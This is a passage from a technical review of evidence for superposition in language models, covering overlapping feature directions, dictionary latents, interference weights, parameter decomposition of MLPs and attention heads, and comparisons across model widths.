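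The overlap affects what the models do. Kozlowski and Boutyline added one scale's direction to the activations on a word, then asked the model to rate the word on another scale. Moving "piano" towards "beautiful", for example, should also make the model more likely to call it soft. Across the pairs of scales, the cosine between the two directions strongly predicted the size and sign of this spillover. The spillovers were much smaller in the 70-billion-parameter model, but so were the intended effects.

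None of this requires superposition, since the smaller model's 3,072 dimensions are more than enough to put all 32 scales at right angles. The directions may overlap because they share a component, such as a general sense of good and bad, which would be composition. The averaging method would pick up any such component, since many of the scales have one pleasant and one unpleasant end.

*From Data Statistics to Feature Geometry* explains why a network short of dimensions would also let related features overlap. Prieto and colleagues trained small networks to squeeze a list of which of 10,000 common words occur in a piece of Wikipedia text through a few hundred dimensions, and to rebuild the list. The rebuilt value of word i is

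ReLU(|w_i|² f_i + Σ (w_i · w_j) f_j + b_i),

where the sum runs over the other words and b_i is a constant. The sum is the interference. The usual account treats it as noise that the ReLU has to remove, but if "December" and "Christmas" tend to occur together, a positive overlap makes each word strengthen the reading of the other. In the extreme case where the two always occur together, the network can give them the same direction with a length of 1/√2. Half of the reading of "Christmas" then comes from "Christmas" and half from "December", and the total is exactly right.

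This arrangement also works with smaller weights. Filtering out interference requires each direction to have a length of about 1, so the squared lengths add up to the number of words. If the model uses the overlap instead, the squared lengths need only add up to the number of dimensions. Weight decay, a penalty on large weights that many training procedures include, therefore favours useful overlap. In Prieto and colleagues' experiments, words with related meanings formed clear clusters at 200 dimensions. The clusters faded by 800 dimensions and returned when the researchers added weight decay. The months formed a circle, as they do in real language models.

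A smaller experiment shows the two kinds of overlap competing. Prieto and colleagues gave a network twelve features whose correlations followed a cycle, like the months of the year. With fewer than six dimensions, the network arranged the features in a circle. With six to ten, it switched to opposed pairs, encoded as h = f1 − f2. With twelve, it gave each feature a direction at right angles to all the others.

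These small networks only had to copy their input, so the results show what text statistics can produce, not what happens inside a language model. They also expose a weakness in the definition of superposition. When overlap is fully constructive, the feature values follow at most m independent patterns, and a linear readout recovers everything. Prieto and colleagues call this linear superposition, but one could equally call the m patterns the features and say there is no superposition. Measuring angles probably could not decide between these descriptions, so overlap between unrelated features is stronger evidence of superposition.

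### Dictionary latents

*Signal in the Noise* (Gong, Lai and colleagues, 2025) measured the cosines between latents in 32,768-latent dictionaries for GPT-2 and the 70-million-parameter Pythia model. In one layer of Pythia's residual stream, 85.5% of the cosines were below 0.1. The stream has 512 dimensions, where random directions would put almost 99% of cosines below 0.1, so about twelve times as many pairs were above that threshold as random directions would produce.

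Some of the excess probably comes from splitting and related latents. Some may also come from a shared offset. If every latent has a component of 0.25 along one common direction, all the cosines rise by about 0.06, whether or not the latents are related. High overlap was still uncommon. When Gong and colleagues grouped latents at a cosine threshold of 0.4, the vast majority of groups had only one member.

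Training can also reduce the overlap. In *Superposition Without Interference*, Miller, Draye and Schölkopf (2026) took a dictionary of 65,536 latents for Gemma 2 2B and trained it further on maths problems, penalising the squared dot products between latents. They then inserted the dictionary halfway through the model, so that everything had to pass through it with only 20 latents active per token, and fine-tuned the model to work with it. A control trained without the penalty had the most overlap, so they conclude that latents don't become orthogonal by themselves. Even the strictest penalty did not significantly change accuracy on school maths problems.

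For 65,536 directions in Gemma's 2,304 dimensions, the Welch bound is 0.0205 and the chance level is 0.0208. The penalty therefore couldn't have made the dictionary as a whole much more orthogonal than a random one. It could remove the overlap above chance, which comes largely from related or duplicated latents. The latents used in maths problems may have overlapped less than chance, because a subset of fewer than 2,304 could all be at right angles to each other.

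To test whether less overlap makes features easier to change separately, Miller and colleagues found twelve latents for first names. Whenever one was active, they replaced it with another latent. In one case they replaced "Mike" with a latent for the prefix "aqua". Given a problem about how many pages Mike writes in a year, the model explained how many Aquaman writes and still got the right answer, 624. Over 3,960 test problems, the replacements worked better with the penalty than without it. This is good evidence that overlap between latents causes side effects, but weak evidence about ordinary models, because Miller and colleagues had retrained this one to suit the dictionary, on a narrow subject that may need far fewer features than general text.

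### Steering with unrelated features

Gong and colleagues looked for side effects without retraining the models. They picked 180 target latents in Pythia and 480 in GPT-2. For each target, they chose other latents with unrelated written descriptions but directions that overlapped with the target's by different amounts. They added one of these directions to the activations and checked whether the model's predictions moved towards the tokens that most activate the target.

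The predictions did shift, and the shift grew with the cosine even after the researchers controlled for any remaining similarity between the descriptions. Part of this follows from geometry, because a push of one unit along a direction with a cosine of 0.4 to the target is also a push of 0.4 units along the target. A later layer could have cancelled the unwanted part by reading with a different vector, as in the two-dimensional example, but these models evidently didn't cancel it completely. For each sentence, Gong and colleagues kept whichever steering strength between −20 and 20 worked best, so the comparisons with random directions matter more than the sizes of the shifts.

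A second method replaced the latent's direction with the gradient of a token that strongly activates the latent. The effects were roughly ten times larger but hardly depended on the overlap, and the target's own gradient worked less well than those of the supposedly interfering latents. The overlap that the cosines measure therefore did not cause these larger effects.

The paper's main claim is that some interference is common to different models. Gong and colleagues collected pieces of text that activate latents overlapping with a target in both small models. They put this text in front of prompts for much larger models and recorded how often tokens of the target type rose into the 30 likeliest predictions. The results for the 70-billion-parameter Llama 3.1 were:

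| Target | Text for the target itself | High-overlap text | Low-overlap text | Random text |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Places | 37% | 28% | 23% | 24% |
| Numbers | 26% | 9% | 7% | 7% |
| Science | 67% | 48% | 44% | 42% |

High-overlap text beat random text by 2 to 6 percentage points, a small but statistically significant difference. Other results were less consistent. For numbers, low-overlap text did slightly better than high-overlap text in both the 8-billion-parameter Llama and Gemma 2 9B. In Pythia, where some of the overlaps came from, high-overlap text for science did worse than random text (23% versus 29%). Several other types of target showed no clear transfer. The evidence that interference carries over to large models is therefore suggestive at best.

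The overlapping features may also be related. Gong and colleagues used two language models to judge 459,229 feature pairs that overlapped strongly in both small models despite having dissimilar descriptions. At least one judge found a plausible link in 27.7% of them. In a separate test with 3,800 pairs, a judge compared a high-overlap pair with a low-overlap pair whose descriptions were equally dissimilar. It chose the high-overlap pair as more closely related 64% of the time, compared with 50% expected by chance. Both judges had labeled the features for Beethoven and frustration unrelated, but the researchers later suspected that texts about his deafness explain the overlap.

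Gong and colleagues take the shared pairs as evidence against the theory that features share neurons by accident, since accidents of random initialization should differ between models. This is reasonable, although a layer has over 500 million pairs of latents, so some would match by chance. The shared pairs are also evidence against the simplest version of superposition, in which any two features that rarely occur together can overlap. If the same pairs overlap in different models, the most likely cause is the training text, and the overlap may then be the useful kind that Prieto and colleagues describe.

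### Interference weights

Interference also affects the connections between features. Elhage and colleagues suggested in 2022 that a network in superposition noisily simulates a much larger and sparser one. If so, some of its connections carry out the larger network's computation, while others, which researchers at Anthropic call interference weights, are by-products of fitting that network into fewer dimensions.

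If one feature adds the vector a to the residual stream and a later one reads the stream with the vector b, the connection between them is called a virtual weight and equals the dot product a · b. Almost every pair of features has a nonzero virtual weight, whether or not the connection is useful. Anthropic researchers found that many virtual weights in Claude 3.5 Haiku had no effect across millions of tokens, because the two features they connect were never active together. The researchers suspected interference but had no further evidence. *A Toy Model of Interference Weights*, an Anthropic note from July 2025, suggests that understanding a whole model from its weights may depend on being able to ignore such connections.

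In August 2026, Turner, Wu and Batson identified individual cases of interference in a trained transformer in *Characterizing interference weights in a tiny language model*. The model has one layer, a 256-dimensional residual stream, a vocabulary of 4,096 tokens and 2.9 million parameters. They replaced its MLP with a transcoder of 4,096 latents and calculated all of the roughly 331 million virtual weights between tokens, positions, latents and outputs.

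The main example is the word ACETYLCHOLINE. After "IN", the model correctly predicts "E", but no single path through the model ranks "E" first. The direct path from the current token scores "Mrs" highest, attention scores "ely" highest, and the MLP scores "ATION" highest. The model predicts "E" because all three paths give it a fairly high score. The largest virtual weight from "IN" is to "utions", which never follows "IN" in the training text.

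To separate useful weights from interference, Turner and colleagues use two measures. Effectiveness estimates how much a weight changes the model's output probabilities. For a weight w on an output token, it is

½ w² × the average of s² p(1 − p),

where s is the activation of the source and p is the probability of the output token. A large weight has little effect if the other paths keep p close to zero. The same weight is about 1,600 times more effective on an output with a probability of 0.2 than on one with a probability of 0.0001. Helpfulness is the average rise in loss when the researcher removes the weight, so it is negative for a harmful one. The weight from "IN" to "utions" is harmful, because it can only take probability away from tokens that do occur. It is also about a thousand times less effective than the most effective weights from "IN", so the harm is tiny.

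The size of a virtual weight was generally a poor guide to its usefulness. Helpful and harmful weights occurred at every size, but the most effective weights were overwhelmingly helpful. Removing the least effective 70% of virtual weights raised the loss by only 0.01, from about 3.38. In a random sample of 7,765 weights, 48% were helpful on average and 13% had no effect. The total harm from the harmful weights was about 8% of the total benefit from the helpful ones.

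The "utions" weight is unusually clean evidence of interference because tokens are known features that don't have to be found with a learned dictionary. The direct path has 16.8 million weights from input tokens to output tokens, all computed from about 2.1 million parameters. Training therefore cannot set each weight separately, and some come out wrong. Turner and colleagues argue that training would have had no reason to make the "utions" weight large if it could have set it directly.

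Unfinished training could be part of the explanation. The model was trained on only 98 million tokens, and its loss was still falling when training stopped. Training also does little to correct a weight that hardly affects the loss. Training the same model with a wider stream would test this, since interference from a shortage of dimensions should shrink while errors from short training should remain. Having more vocabulary tokens than stream dimensions is the trivial kind of superposition, which even models with random weights have. The example shows that this kind measurably harms a trained model, but it is weaker evidence about how many abstract features share the stream.

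Deleting the interference from the virtual weights did not leave a sparse model, although it should have if the weights between the right features consisted of a few useful connections and a lot of interference. Keeping every helpful weight would still leave tens of millions, far more than the original model's 2.9 million parameters. Turner and colleagues suspect that tokens and transcoder latents are the wrong units, and that the model may use simpler ones, such as parts of speech, which would be another case of composition.

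### Directions that don't add up

All these measures assume that a direction has a fixed meaning. Scaling directions to length 1 assumes that a vector's length represents how strong a feature is, not which feature it is. Adding up interference from many features assumes that when vectors are added, their effects add too. Hewitt rejects both assumptions as a basis for interpretability research because of his experiments with trained steering vectors.

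Both of his experiments show that cosines in particular can mislead researchers about how vectors affect a model. In one, a single vector steers towards four tasks at four strengths, so the four interventions have a cosine of 1 with one another, although their effects are unrelated. In the other, the sum of two vectors overlaps with both of them, but the model doesn't respond to it as a mixture.

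Hewitt anticipates the objection that his vectors are less natural than the directions in dictionaries and probes, which come from activations the model produces by itself. He disagrees, because an average of activations is also an odd object in a high-dimensional space, and trained vectors steer better. He asks anyone who relies on the distinction to define it. But the distinction seems to matter for claims about superposition, which concern what a model represents on ordinary text. Hewitt accepts that some directions may still behave linearly.

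Other work suggests that vectors can depart from the linear picture even when they weren't designed to. Braun (2026), in *Understanding Unreliability of Steering Vectors in Language Models*, found that steering vectors for the same behaviour can point in different directions and work equally well. The cosine between the vectors for two behaviours therefore depends on which vector the researcher found for each. He also found that steering is unreliable where a single direction approximates the behaviour poorly. Subbiah, Hall and McKeown (2026), in *On the Limits of Steering Vectors for Preference-Aligned Generation*, tried several ways to combine steering vectors for different writing traits. With every method, the traits became much weaker as the number of vectors grew. Interference could cause this, but so could dilution. If four vectors of equal length at right angles are added and their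 sum is held to a fixed length, each vector can be only half that length.

The linear assumption therefore has to be checked case by case. It held in Kozlowski and Boutyline's results, where the cosines predicted the spillovers, though only at one steering strength. In Gong and colleagues' results, it held for latent directions but not for gradients. The direct path from tokens to outputs in Turner and colleagues' model needs no check, because the model has no normalization and the path consists only of matrix multiplications. Hewitt's objection therefore doesn't apply to the interference from "IN" to "utions". In a deep model, a virtual weight between distant layers leaves out the effects of the layers in between, so a researcher would have to vary the source feature over several natural strengths and see whether the target responds in proportion.

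## Telling superposition in the residual stream from superposition in neurons

Finding more features than dimensions in the residual stream doesn't show that any MLP layer represents more features than it has neurons. The stream only stores results for later layers to read, while an MLP layer computes them with a nonlinear function that favours one feature per neuron.

Much of the evidence from dictionaries therefore concerns only the residual stream. The counts of recurring latents in GPT-2, Pythia and Llama all come from the stream itself or from MLP outputs before they are added to it. The main dictionary count for neurons is still from 2023, for a one-layer model with 512 neurons.

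### Counting what the stream carries

The simplest argument for superposition in the stream is that a model reads more values from it than it has dimensions. Llama 3 8B has a vocabulary of 128,256 tokens and a stream with 4,096 dimensions. After the last layer, the unembedding computes a score for each token in the vocabulary by taking a dot product with the stream, which gives about 31 scores per dimension.

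These scores are all linear functions of the same 4,096 numbers, so 4,096 well-chosen scores determine the rest. Two dimensions are enough to rank any single token first. If all 128,256 tokens were spaced evenly around a circle, a vector pointing at one token would give that token the highest score, though only by about a billionth. But the circle cannot represent two tokens at once, because the sum of their vectors gives the highest scores to the tokens between them.

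Composition is a further problem. Suppose a model scores "dog", "dogs", "cat" and "cats" using two features, one for dog or cat and one for singular or plural:

| Token | Dog (+1) or cat (−1) | Plural (+1) or singular (−1) |
|---|---|---|
| dog | +1 | −1 |
| dogs | +1 | +1 |
| cat | −1 | −1 |
| cats | −1 | +1 |

The model can rank any of the four tokens first, so four outputs can be read from two dimensions, but there are only two features. A sign of this is that the scores of "dog" and "cats" always add up to the same total as those of "dogs" and "cat", so the model can never rank both "dog" and "cats" above the other two.

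The count therefore supports superposition only if a model can raise the scores of unrelated tokens together without raising many others. Llama has enough dimensions for this. With 128,000 random directions in 4,096 dimensions, about 100 can be active before a simple threshold gives nearly as many false readings as true ones. The best evidence that a shortage of dimensions affects a trained model comes from Turner and colleagues' one-layer model, in which "IN" raises the score of "utions", a token that never follows it.

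A second way to count is by what the layers write to the stream. Llama's neurons alone add 112 output vectors per dimension of the stream, and attention layers write there too. But later layers can erase information that is no longer useful, and early layers seem to overwrite the pieces of split words. A total over all layers therefore overstates how many different features the stream can carry at a single depth, which is the number that matters.

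### The case against superposition in neurons

Linsefors thinks that the residual stream has something like superposition and the neurons don't. Her claim covers only networks that are well trained and close to full capacity, because a network with spare capacity doesn't need to compress anything. Her four reasons are that superposition everywhere would cause too much interference, that the stream needs compression much more than the neurons do, that error correction is probably not worthwhile, and that the VPD method has found fewer working parts in a model's MLPs than there are neurons.

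False detections rise much faster than the interference that causes them. In the earlier example of 100 active features among 128,000, a threshold of 0.5 gives about 90 false detections. If the neurons added independent interference as large as the stream's, the total interference would be only 1.4 times as large, but the number of false detections would rise to about 1,500. A neuron that belongs to one feature can remove the interference it picks up from the stream with its threshold. A shared neuron is active for several features, so interference has to be removed from its output as well.

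The residual stream also needs more compression than the neurons do. Each of Llama's MLP layers has 14,336 neurons, 3.5 times the width of the stream, and has to hold only its own results. The stream therefore probably has more superposition, but the neurons may have some too, since 14,336 may still be too few for all the features a layer could usefully detect.

Language models know more facts than they have neurons. *MLPs are Hebbian Memories* (Garcia, Liu and colleagues, 2026) shows how this can happen. The researchers calculate an MLP's weights directly from a list of facts, without training, and the resulting layer works inside a transformer. In this kind of Hebbian memory, each fact slightly changes weights that all the facts share. Storing F facts takes on the order of F log F parameters, so the number of facts the MLP can store depends on its number of weights and not directly on its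 number of neurons.

A neuron in Llama 3 8B has 12,288 weights. If each weight could store one bit, and each fact took 17 bits, enough to pick one of 128,000 answers, one neuron's weights could store about 700 facts. The number of facts a model knows is therefore a poor guide to how many features its neurons represent. But the construction doesn't show what the neurons in a trained model do. If each stored fact is a separate feature that can be recovered from the neurons' activations, such a layer is still in superposition.

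### Splitting a small model's weights into parts

Linsefors's fourth reason is the only one that is based on measurements of a language model. *Interpreting Language Model Parameters* (Bushnaq, Braun et al., 2026) applied adversarial parameter decomposition (VPD), which splits up a model's weights instead of its activations, to a four-layer transformer with 67 million parameters. Linsefors co-wrote the paper, which came from Goodfire and the MATS research programme.

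The method works as follows:

1. It writes each weight matrix as a sum of simple pieces, W ≈ u₁v₁ᵀ + u₂v₂ᵀ + …, plus a small remainder. Each piece reads the input along one direction v and writes along one direction u. There can be more pieces than the matrix has rows or columns, which allows for superposition.
2. A second network estimates, for each token, how necessary each piece is, from 0 to 1.
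3. Training switches off the unnecessary pieces, fully or partly, and penalises any change in the model's output. Some of these combinations are random, and an optimiser picks others to do as much damage as possible.
4. Further penalties keep down the number of pieces that each token needs and how often the model needs any one piece.

The penalty on frequent use is meant to separate unrelated circuits that have ended up in one piece. Suppose a piece contains two circuits, each necessary on a different 250 of 1,000 tokens. Splitting it leaves the total number of uses at 500, so the method adds a penalty that grows roughly as n log₂(1 + n) for a piece with n uses. Splitting then lowers the penalty from about 4,480 for the combined piece to about 3,990 for the two separate pieces together.

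Bushnaq and colleagues allowed for 38,912 pieces across the model's 24 matrices, and 9,972 were live, meaning that their average importance was above one in a million. Each layer has six matrices, four in attention and two in the MLP:

| Layer | Live pieces, all six matrices | Necessary per token | MLP neurons |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 3,709 | 45 | 3,072 |
| 1 | 848 | 19 | 3,072 |
| 2 | 1,943 | 50 | 3,072 |
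| 3 | 3,472 | 92 | 3,072 |
| Total | 9,972 | 205 | 12,288 |

Even with attention included, the whole model has fewer live pieces than neurons. Unlike the size of a dictionary, this number doesn't seem to depend on the maximum the researchers set. It stayed about the same when they varied that maximum from half to four times the original.

A piece is not quite a feature, though. The pieces of an MLP's first matrix correspond to the layer's inputs, and a few inputs can combine in many ways. For example, 200 pieces, one for each of 100 possible first words and 100 possible second words, could supply the inputs for 10,000 word-pair detectors. The pieces of the second matrix are a better guide to what the layer has computed, because each one passes a particular pattern of neuron activations on to the residual stream. The totals in the table cover that matrix and five others, so it probably has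 fewer live pieces than the layer has neurons, even in layers 0 and 3.

The count is probably too low. When Bushnaq and colleagues kept only the pieces that VPD marked as necessary, the loss rose from 2.71 to 2.94, a level the original model had reached after 12% of its training. The equivalent figure for a dictionary of one layer of GPT-4 was 10%, so this isn't unusually bad, but it means the necessary pieces leave out much of what the model learned later, which probably includes many rare features. Some live pieces also seem to mix unrelated things. One in layer 0 is active on female names and text about women, but also in other contexts, particularly scientific ones.

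VPD may also be biased against finding superposition. Bushnaq and colleagues explain that circuits in superposition each add a little noise even when the model isn't using them. If 1,000 unused circuits each add 0.01 or −0.01 at random, the total is typically about 0.3. An optimiser that switched off only the negative ones would raise the total to about 5 and change the model's output, so VPD could reject a correct decomposition. Bushnaq and colleagues reduce this risk by stopping the optimiser from tailoring its choices to individual texts.

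The finished decomposition withstood 20 steps of this optimisation fairly well but failed badly at 160. Either a faulty decomposition or harmless interference between superposed circuits could cause this failure, and the test doesn't distinguish between them. A comment on *Interpreting language model parameters*, the forum post announcing the work, says that circuits that are all in use on every token would be hard to separate with VPD. This limitation matters less for superposition, which relies on features being rare.

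Layer 1 is hard for both sides to explain. Attention accounts for 386 of its 848 live pieces and the two MLP matrices for the other 462, so there are nearly seven neurons per MLP piece. The layer may need several neurons to compute one thing, which would fit Linsefors's view. But it may also have spare capacity, or contain many mechanisms that VPD missed, and in either case we could infer little from it about a layer with no spare capacity.

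### Computing more features than there are neurons

In theory, a layer can compute more features than it has neurons. *Toy Models of Superposition* gave an example in which 40 neurons compute 100 absolute values, and *A Capacity-Based Rationale for Multi-Head Attention* (2025) lists later work that proves upper and lower bounds for narrow MLPs. These results show that neuron superposition is possible, but not that training a language model produces it.

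One well-known toy example has turned out to be misleading. In 2025, Braun and colleagues trained a network with 50 neurons to compute the ReLU of each of 100 inputs, and it did better than it would have by computing 50 of them perfectly and ignoring the rest. *Compressed Computation is (probably) not Computation in Superposition* traces this advantage to an accident of the set-up. The network's noisy residual stream mixed the inputs, so the task was in effect to produce ReLU(x) + Mx, where M is a fixed mixing matrix. The advantage grew with the size of M and vanished without it, and the neurons mostly aligned with the 50 strongest directions of M.

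This criticism doesn't apply to the absolute-value network, which had no residual stream, but it does show that a low loss with few neurons is weak evidence of superposition, because the network may be exploiting some other regularity in the task. That is a bigger worry in a language model, where nobody can write down the exact function a layer should compute.

Theory predicts that a network computing in superposition must suppress small false signals while preserving real ones, so it should be less sensitive to a disturbance in an arbitrary direction than to one along a feature. Ferreira da Silva and Heimersheim (2026), in *Evidence for feature-specific error correction in LLMs*, tested this by adding small disturbances to the residual streams of language models. The models were robust to these disturbances, but how robust depended on the direction.

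Error correction of this kind would weaken Linsefors's third reason, but it isn't clear evidence of superposition in the neurons. Suppose every feature has its own neuron with a threshold of 0.5, and only the residual stream is in superposition. A push of 0.5 along a feature's direction is enough to activate its neuron. A push in a random direction of a 4,096-dimensional stream has only about 1/64 of its length along a typical feature's direction, so it would have to be about 32 units long to activate that feature's neuron. Neurons that each represent a single feature would therefore also respond more to feature directions than to arbitrary ones.

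### Attention heads

An attention layer consists of several heads. For each token, a head compares that token's query vector with the key vectors of earlier tokens, uses the results to weight those tokens, and copies information from them. Each head therefore has one attention pattern per token, but there might be more reasons for one token to attend to another than there are heads in the layer.

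*Towards Understanding the Nature of Attention with Low-Rank Sparse Decomposition* (2025) calls this attention superposition and looks for it by learning small attention units that do one job each. About 25% of the learned units spread over several heads, while most are mainly in one head. The paper also cites dictionary latents that draw on several heads, and an artificial case in which five known units share two heads. The artificial case shows that attention superposition can happen, but the learned units show only that some jobs in a language model are distributed across heads.

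Using VPD, Bushnaq and colleagues found 15 live pieces in layer 1's query matrix and 48 in its key matrix, which allow 720 pairings across only six heads. Most of these pieces have weights in every head. One query piece produced much of the attention to recent tokens, and removing its interaction with a single key piece destroyed that attention in every head that had a fair amount of it. The head that attends most to the previous token puts only about 60% of its attention there, and it also helps find earlier punctuation.

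So heads can share a job and can also have several jobs each. However, superposition is a way to pack rare features, and the two pieces behind attention to recent tokens are in use on more than 96% of tokens. A simpler reason to spread this job out is that each head can read only 128 of the stream's 768 dimensions. The heads seem to read largely different parts, so together they can copy more about the previous token than one head could. A rarer job, detecting phrases such as "it is" and "there are", is done mostly by one head, with a smaller contribution from a second.

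Other evidence comes from how attention heads depend on one another. *Strategy Coopetition Explains the Emergence and Transience of In-Context Learning* (2025) describes a small transformer whose second-layer heads seem to do the same thing on average, each giving the correct token about 80% of its attention. But their patterns differ on individual sequences, and making one head's attention sharper often made the whole network worse. The paper calls this preliminary evidence of superposition. It is good evidence that the heads work together, but heads that jointly compute a single feature would behave the same way.

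### What is established for each location

Superposition in the residual stream is well supported. The vocabulary contains more tokens than the residual stream has dimensions, and the resulting interference can be measured in at least one trained model. For more abstract features, the evidence comes from learned dictionaries. It would fail only if nearly all their recurring latents were combinations of a much smaller set of features.

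The best evidence of superposition in neurons is that small groups of neurons in early layers detect word pairs, while each neuron also responds to unrelated phrases. This shows that features share neurons, but not that a layer has more features than neurons. In larger models, Tigges and colleagues found that most neurons have one main function, and Shone and Dunlap rarely found a neuron that added two unrelated concepts at once. Linsefors's view is therefore plausible for most layers and least plausible for the early ones. Researchers could test it better by applying VPD to a larger model, counting the live pieces of each MLP's second matrix, and checking that those pieces preserve the model's predictions on rare phrases.

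The evidence for superposition is weakest in attention. Some jobs are clearly spread over several heads, but nobody has shown that a language model's attention layer performs more separate jobs than it could without superposition.

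## Comparing models of different width and size

If language models use superposition because they have too few dimensions, each pair of features should interfere less in a wider model, since two random directions overlap less in a wider space. A wider model should also have room for rarer features. Some features that shared neurons in a small model should get their own neurons in a larger one, starting with the most useful features.

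Under these predictions, a wider model could have either more or less superposition. Suppose a layer represents 10,000 features in 1,000 dimensions and its width doubles. The layer goes from ten features per dimension to five if the number of features stays the same, but to fifteen if it grows to 30,000. Total interference could also rise or fall, depending on how many features are active at once. With 50 other features active at strength 1, the typical interference in a reading is √(50/512) ≈ 0.31 in 512 dimensions and √(50/4,096) ≈ 0.11 in 4,096. If the wider model has 400 other features active, the interference is 0.31 again.

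### What a fair comparison holds fixed

Shi and colleagues measure the degree of superposition by the number of features that can be read back per dimension, for a given type of decoder, distribution of feature values and error. A comparison between models has to hold all three fixed, which in practice means using the same text, list of features and standard of accuracy. The training data and architecture should also match, or they could explain any difference.

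The Pythia models come closest, because their developers trained every size on the same data in the same order. But the larger ones are deeper as well as wider:

| Pythia model | Layers | Width | Neurons per layer |
|---|---|---|---|
| 70M | 6 | 512 | 2,048 |
| 410M | 24 | 1,024 | 4,096 |
| 1B | 16 | 2,048 | 8,192 |
| 1.4B | 24 | 2,048 | 8,192 |
| 6.9B | 32 | 4,096 | 16,384 |

The 410M and 1.4B models are a good pair for studying width, since both have 24 layers and the 1.4B model is twice as wide. The 1B and 1.4B models differ mainly in depth. Even a good pair can't separate the two types of superposition, though, because every Pythia layer has four neurons per residual stream dimension, so widening the stream always adds neurons.

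### Overlap between output tokens

Liu, Liu and Gore (2025), in *Superposition Yields Robust Neural Scaling*, measured overlap between the rows of the unembedding, which has one row of weights for each token in the vocabulary. They scaled every row to length 1 and averaged the squared cosine over all pairs. They did this for four families of open models: OPT (125 million to 66 billion parameters), Qwen2.5 (0.5 to 72 billion), Pythia (70 million to 12 billion) and the four sizes of GPT-2.

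The average fell roughly in inverse proportion to the width. The measurements were noisy, and Liu and colleagues did not fit a line to them, so there is no measured exponent for the overlap itself.

Random directions would give the same result, so an untrained unembedding would pass this test. It would also pass their other test for superposition, which requires every token to have a row of nonzero length even though there are far more tokens than dimensions. In small networks trained on artificial data, they found that the overlaps usually varied less from pair to pair than overlaps between random directions. They report no such comparison for the language models.

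The measurement also treats each token as a feature. It covers only the trivial kind of superposition, in which the vocabulary is larger than the model's width, and only at its output. It does not measure the middle layers, where one would expect the more abstract features.

Liu and colleagues' argument from the models' loss is more informative. They trained small networks to compress and rebuild up to 10,240 features, and used weight decay to control how much superposition occurred. With weak superposition, a network represented about as many features as it had dimensions and dropped the rest, so its loss depended on how common the dropped features were. Networks with strong superposition represented all the features, and their loss was roughly inversely proportional to their width for a wide range of feature frequencies.

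The two cases predict very different losses for language, where a token's frequency is roughly inversely proportional to its rank. Under that rule, the 512 most common of 50,000 tokens make up about 60% of text, and the 4,096 most common about 78%. If a model represented only the most common tokens, one per dimension, widening it from 512 to 4,096 dimensions would therefore reduce its loss by slightly less than half. With strong superposition, the loss should fall to about an eighth of its original value.

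To test this on the language models, Liu and colleagues fitted the formula

L = C / m^α + a constant,

where L is the loss and m is the width. The constant covers the part of the loss that doesn't depend on model size, such as the unpredictability of the text, and it could differ for each of the 16 combinations of model family and test dataset. The fitted α was 0.91 ± 0.04. For DeepMind's Chinchilla models, they inferred 0.88 ± 0.06 from published results. Both are close to the value of 1 that strong superposition predicts.

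However, the wider models were also deeper. In the Chinchilla family, the number of parameters grew as the width to the power of 2.52, so doubling the width multiplied it by about 5.7. At fixed depth, it would have grown by a factor of four. Liu and colleagues accept that depth contributes to the loss. They argue that in well-proportioned models its contribution should shrink at a similar rate to that of width, which is plausible but untested. They also cite a theory that predicts the same exponent without superposition, because a wider network averages out noise over more parameters with the same function. They think this theory applies mainly to networks with spare capacity. An exponent near 1 is therefore consistent with superposition but could also arise without it.

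### Probes across seven model sizes

Gurnee and colleagues compared how many neurons it takes to detect the same named features in seven Pythia models. For each feature, they reported the score of the best layer in each model.

On average, detecting a feature took fewer neurons in larger models, but the trend varied by feature. Programming languages and facts about people became easier to detect with few neurons as the models grew. Parts of speech and compound words changed surprisingly little. The smallest models seemed to use the fewest neurons for some of the simplest features of the text. Many individual features stayed the same or varied with no clear pattern.

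Gurnee and colleagues suggest two causes. The first is that models learn features roughly in order of how much they reduce the loss. Even the smallest models would then have the basic features, while rarer ones would get their own neurons only in larger models. The second is that a feature in a small model can split into several in a larger one. A small model might have one neuron for text in capital letters, while a larger one has separate neurons for abbreviations, constants in Python code and emphatic online posts. A probe for capital letters would then need several neurons in the larger model, so testing a fixed list of features can make a model look less sparse just because its own features have become more specific.

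The comparison also favours larger models, because they have more neurons to choose from. The largest has over 40 times as many as the smallest. The researchers' random baseline doesn't correct for this, because it used arbitrary mixtures of neurons rather than the best of a large number. Running the same probes on untrained models of each size would help.

The result for compound words is the most relevant to superposition because compound words provide the best evidence that features share neurons. If features share neurons only because a layer has too few, an eightfold increase in neurons per layer should have made compound words easier to detect with one neuron, but it made little difference. The larger models may have used the extra neurons for more word pairs, so the shortage persisted, or the sharing may have another cause. Gurnee and colleagues also show that neuron 0 of layer 1 responds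 to many unrelated phrases in all seven models. One neuron per model isn't enough to tell whether such neurons become rarer in larger models, as they should if features share neurons by chance.

### Neurons that recur across models

Another way to look for features that gain their own neurons is to find neurons that behave alike in separately trained models. In *Neuron Populations Exhibit Divergent Selectivity with Scale*, Dravid, Bahri and colleagues (2026) ran pairs of similarly sized models on about 10 million tokens and correlated the activations of every neuron in one model with those of every neuron in the other. They kept the pairs of neurons that were each other's best match. The models came from the Pythia, GPT-2, OPT and Qwen2.5 families and ranged from about 100 million to 30 billion parameters.

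The number of matched neurons grew as the total number of neurons raised to a power between about 0.5 and 0.7. A model with ten times as many neurons would have three to five times as many matched ones, so their share would fall by half or more. Untrained models had few matches and showed no trend with size, so the growth in trained models was not just a result of having more neurons to compare.

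Matched neurons were also more selective in larger models. Dravid and colleagues compared each neuron's output vector with every token's row of the unembedding and measured how concentrated the similarity was on a few tokens. In Pythia, this concentration rose with model size for matched neurons and stayed near zero for the rest. Matched neurons in larger models were also more often active on code and mathematics, although all the Pythia models had the same training data. In the 6.9-billion-parameter model, a single matched neuron identified JavaScript among code in several languages with an F1 of 0.98.

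They explain the growth rate with a model of how a network divides its neurons among features. Feature r, counting from the most important, has importance r^(−β), with β greater than 1. Its isolation s_r measures how far the best neuron for it responds to that feature and not to others. With N neurons, the network chooses the values of s_r to maximise

Σ r^(−β) log(1 + s_r), subject to Σ s_r ≤ κN,

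where κ is a constant. The logarithm means that isolating a badly mixed feature helps more than further cleaning up a clean one. The solution is s_r = (r₀/r)^β − 1 for features up to a cutoff rank r₀, and zero for the rest, which stay mixed. Because most of the budget goes to the most important features, r₀ grows only as N^(1/β). With β = 2, a hundred times as many neurons would isolate ten times as many features. The observed powers correspond to β between about 1.4 and 2.

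This agrees well with the prediction that features gain their own neurons in order of importance. But the calculation assumes that the network has more features than neurons at every size, so the agreement does not test that assumption.

The unmatched neurons are not necessarily in superposition. Two models might divide the same subject into different sets of clean neurons, which would match poorly. The selectivity measure is also limited to tokens, so a neuron with one clear job could score near zero if its output mainly affects later layers. This may partly explain why most neurons look unselective here, while Cammarata estimated that about 90% of neuron sides have one main job.

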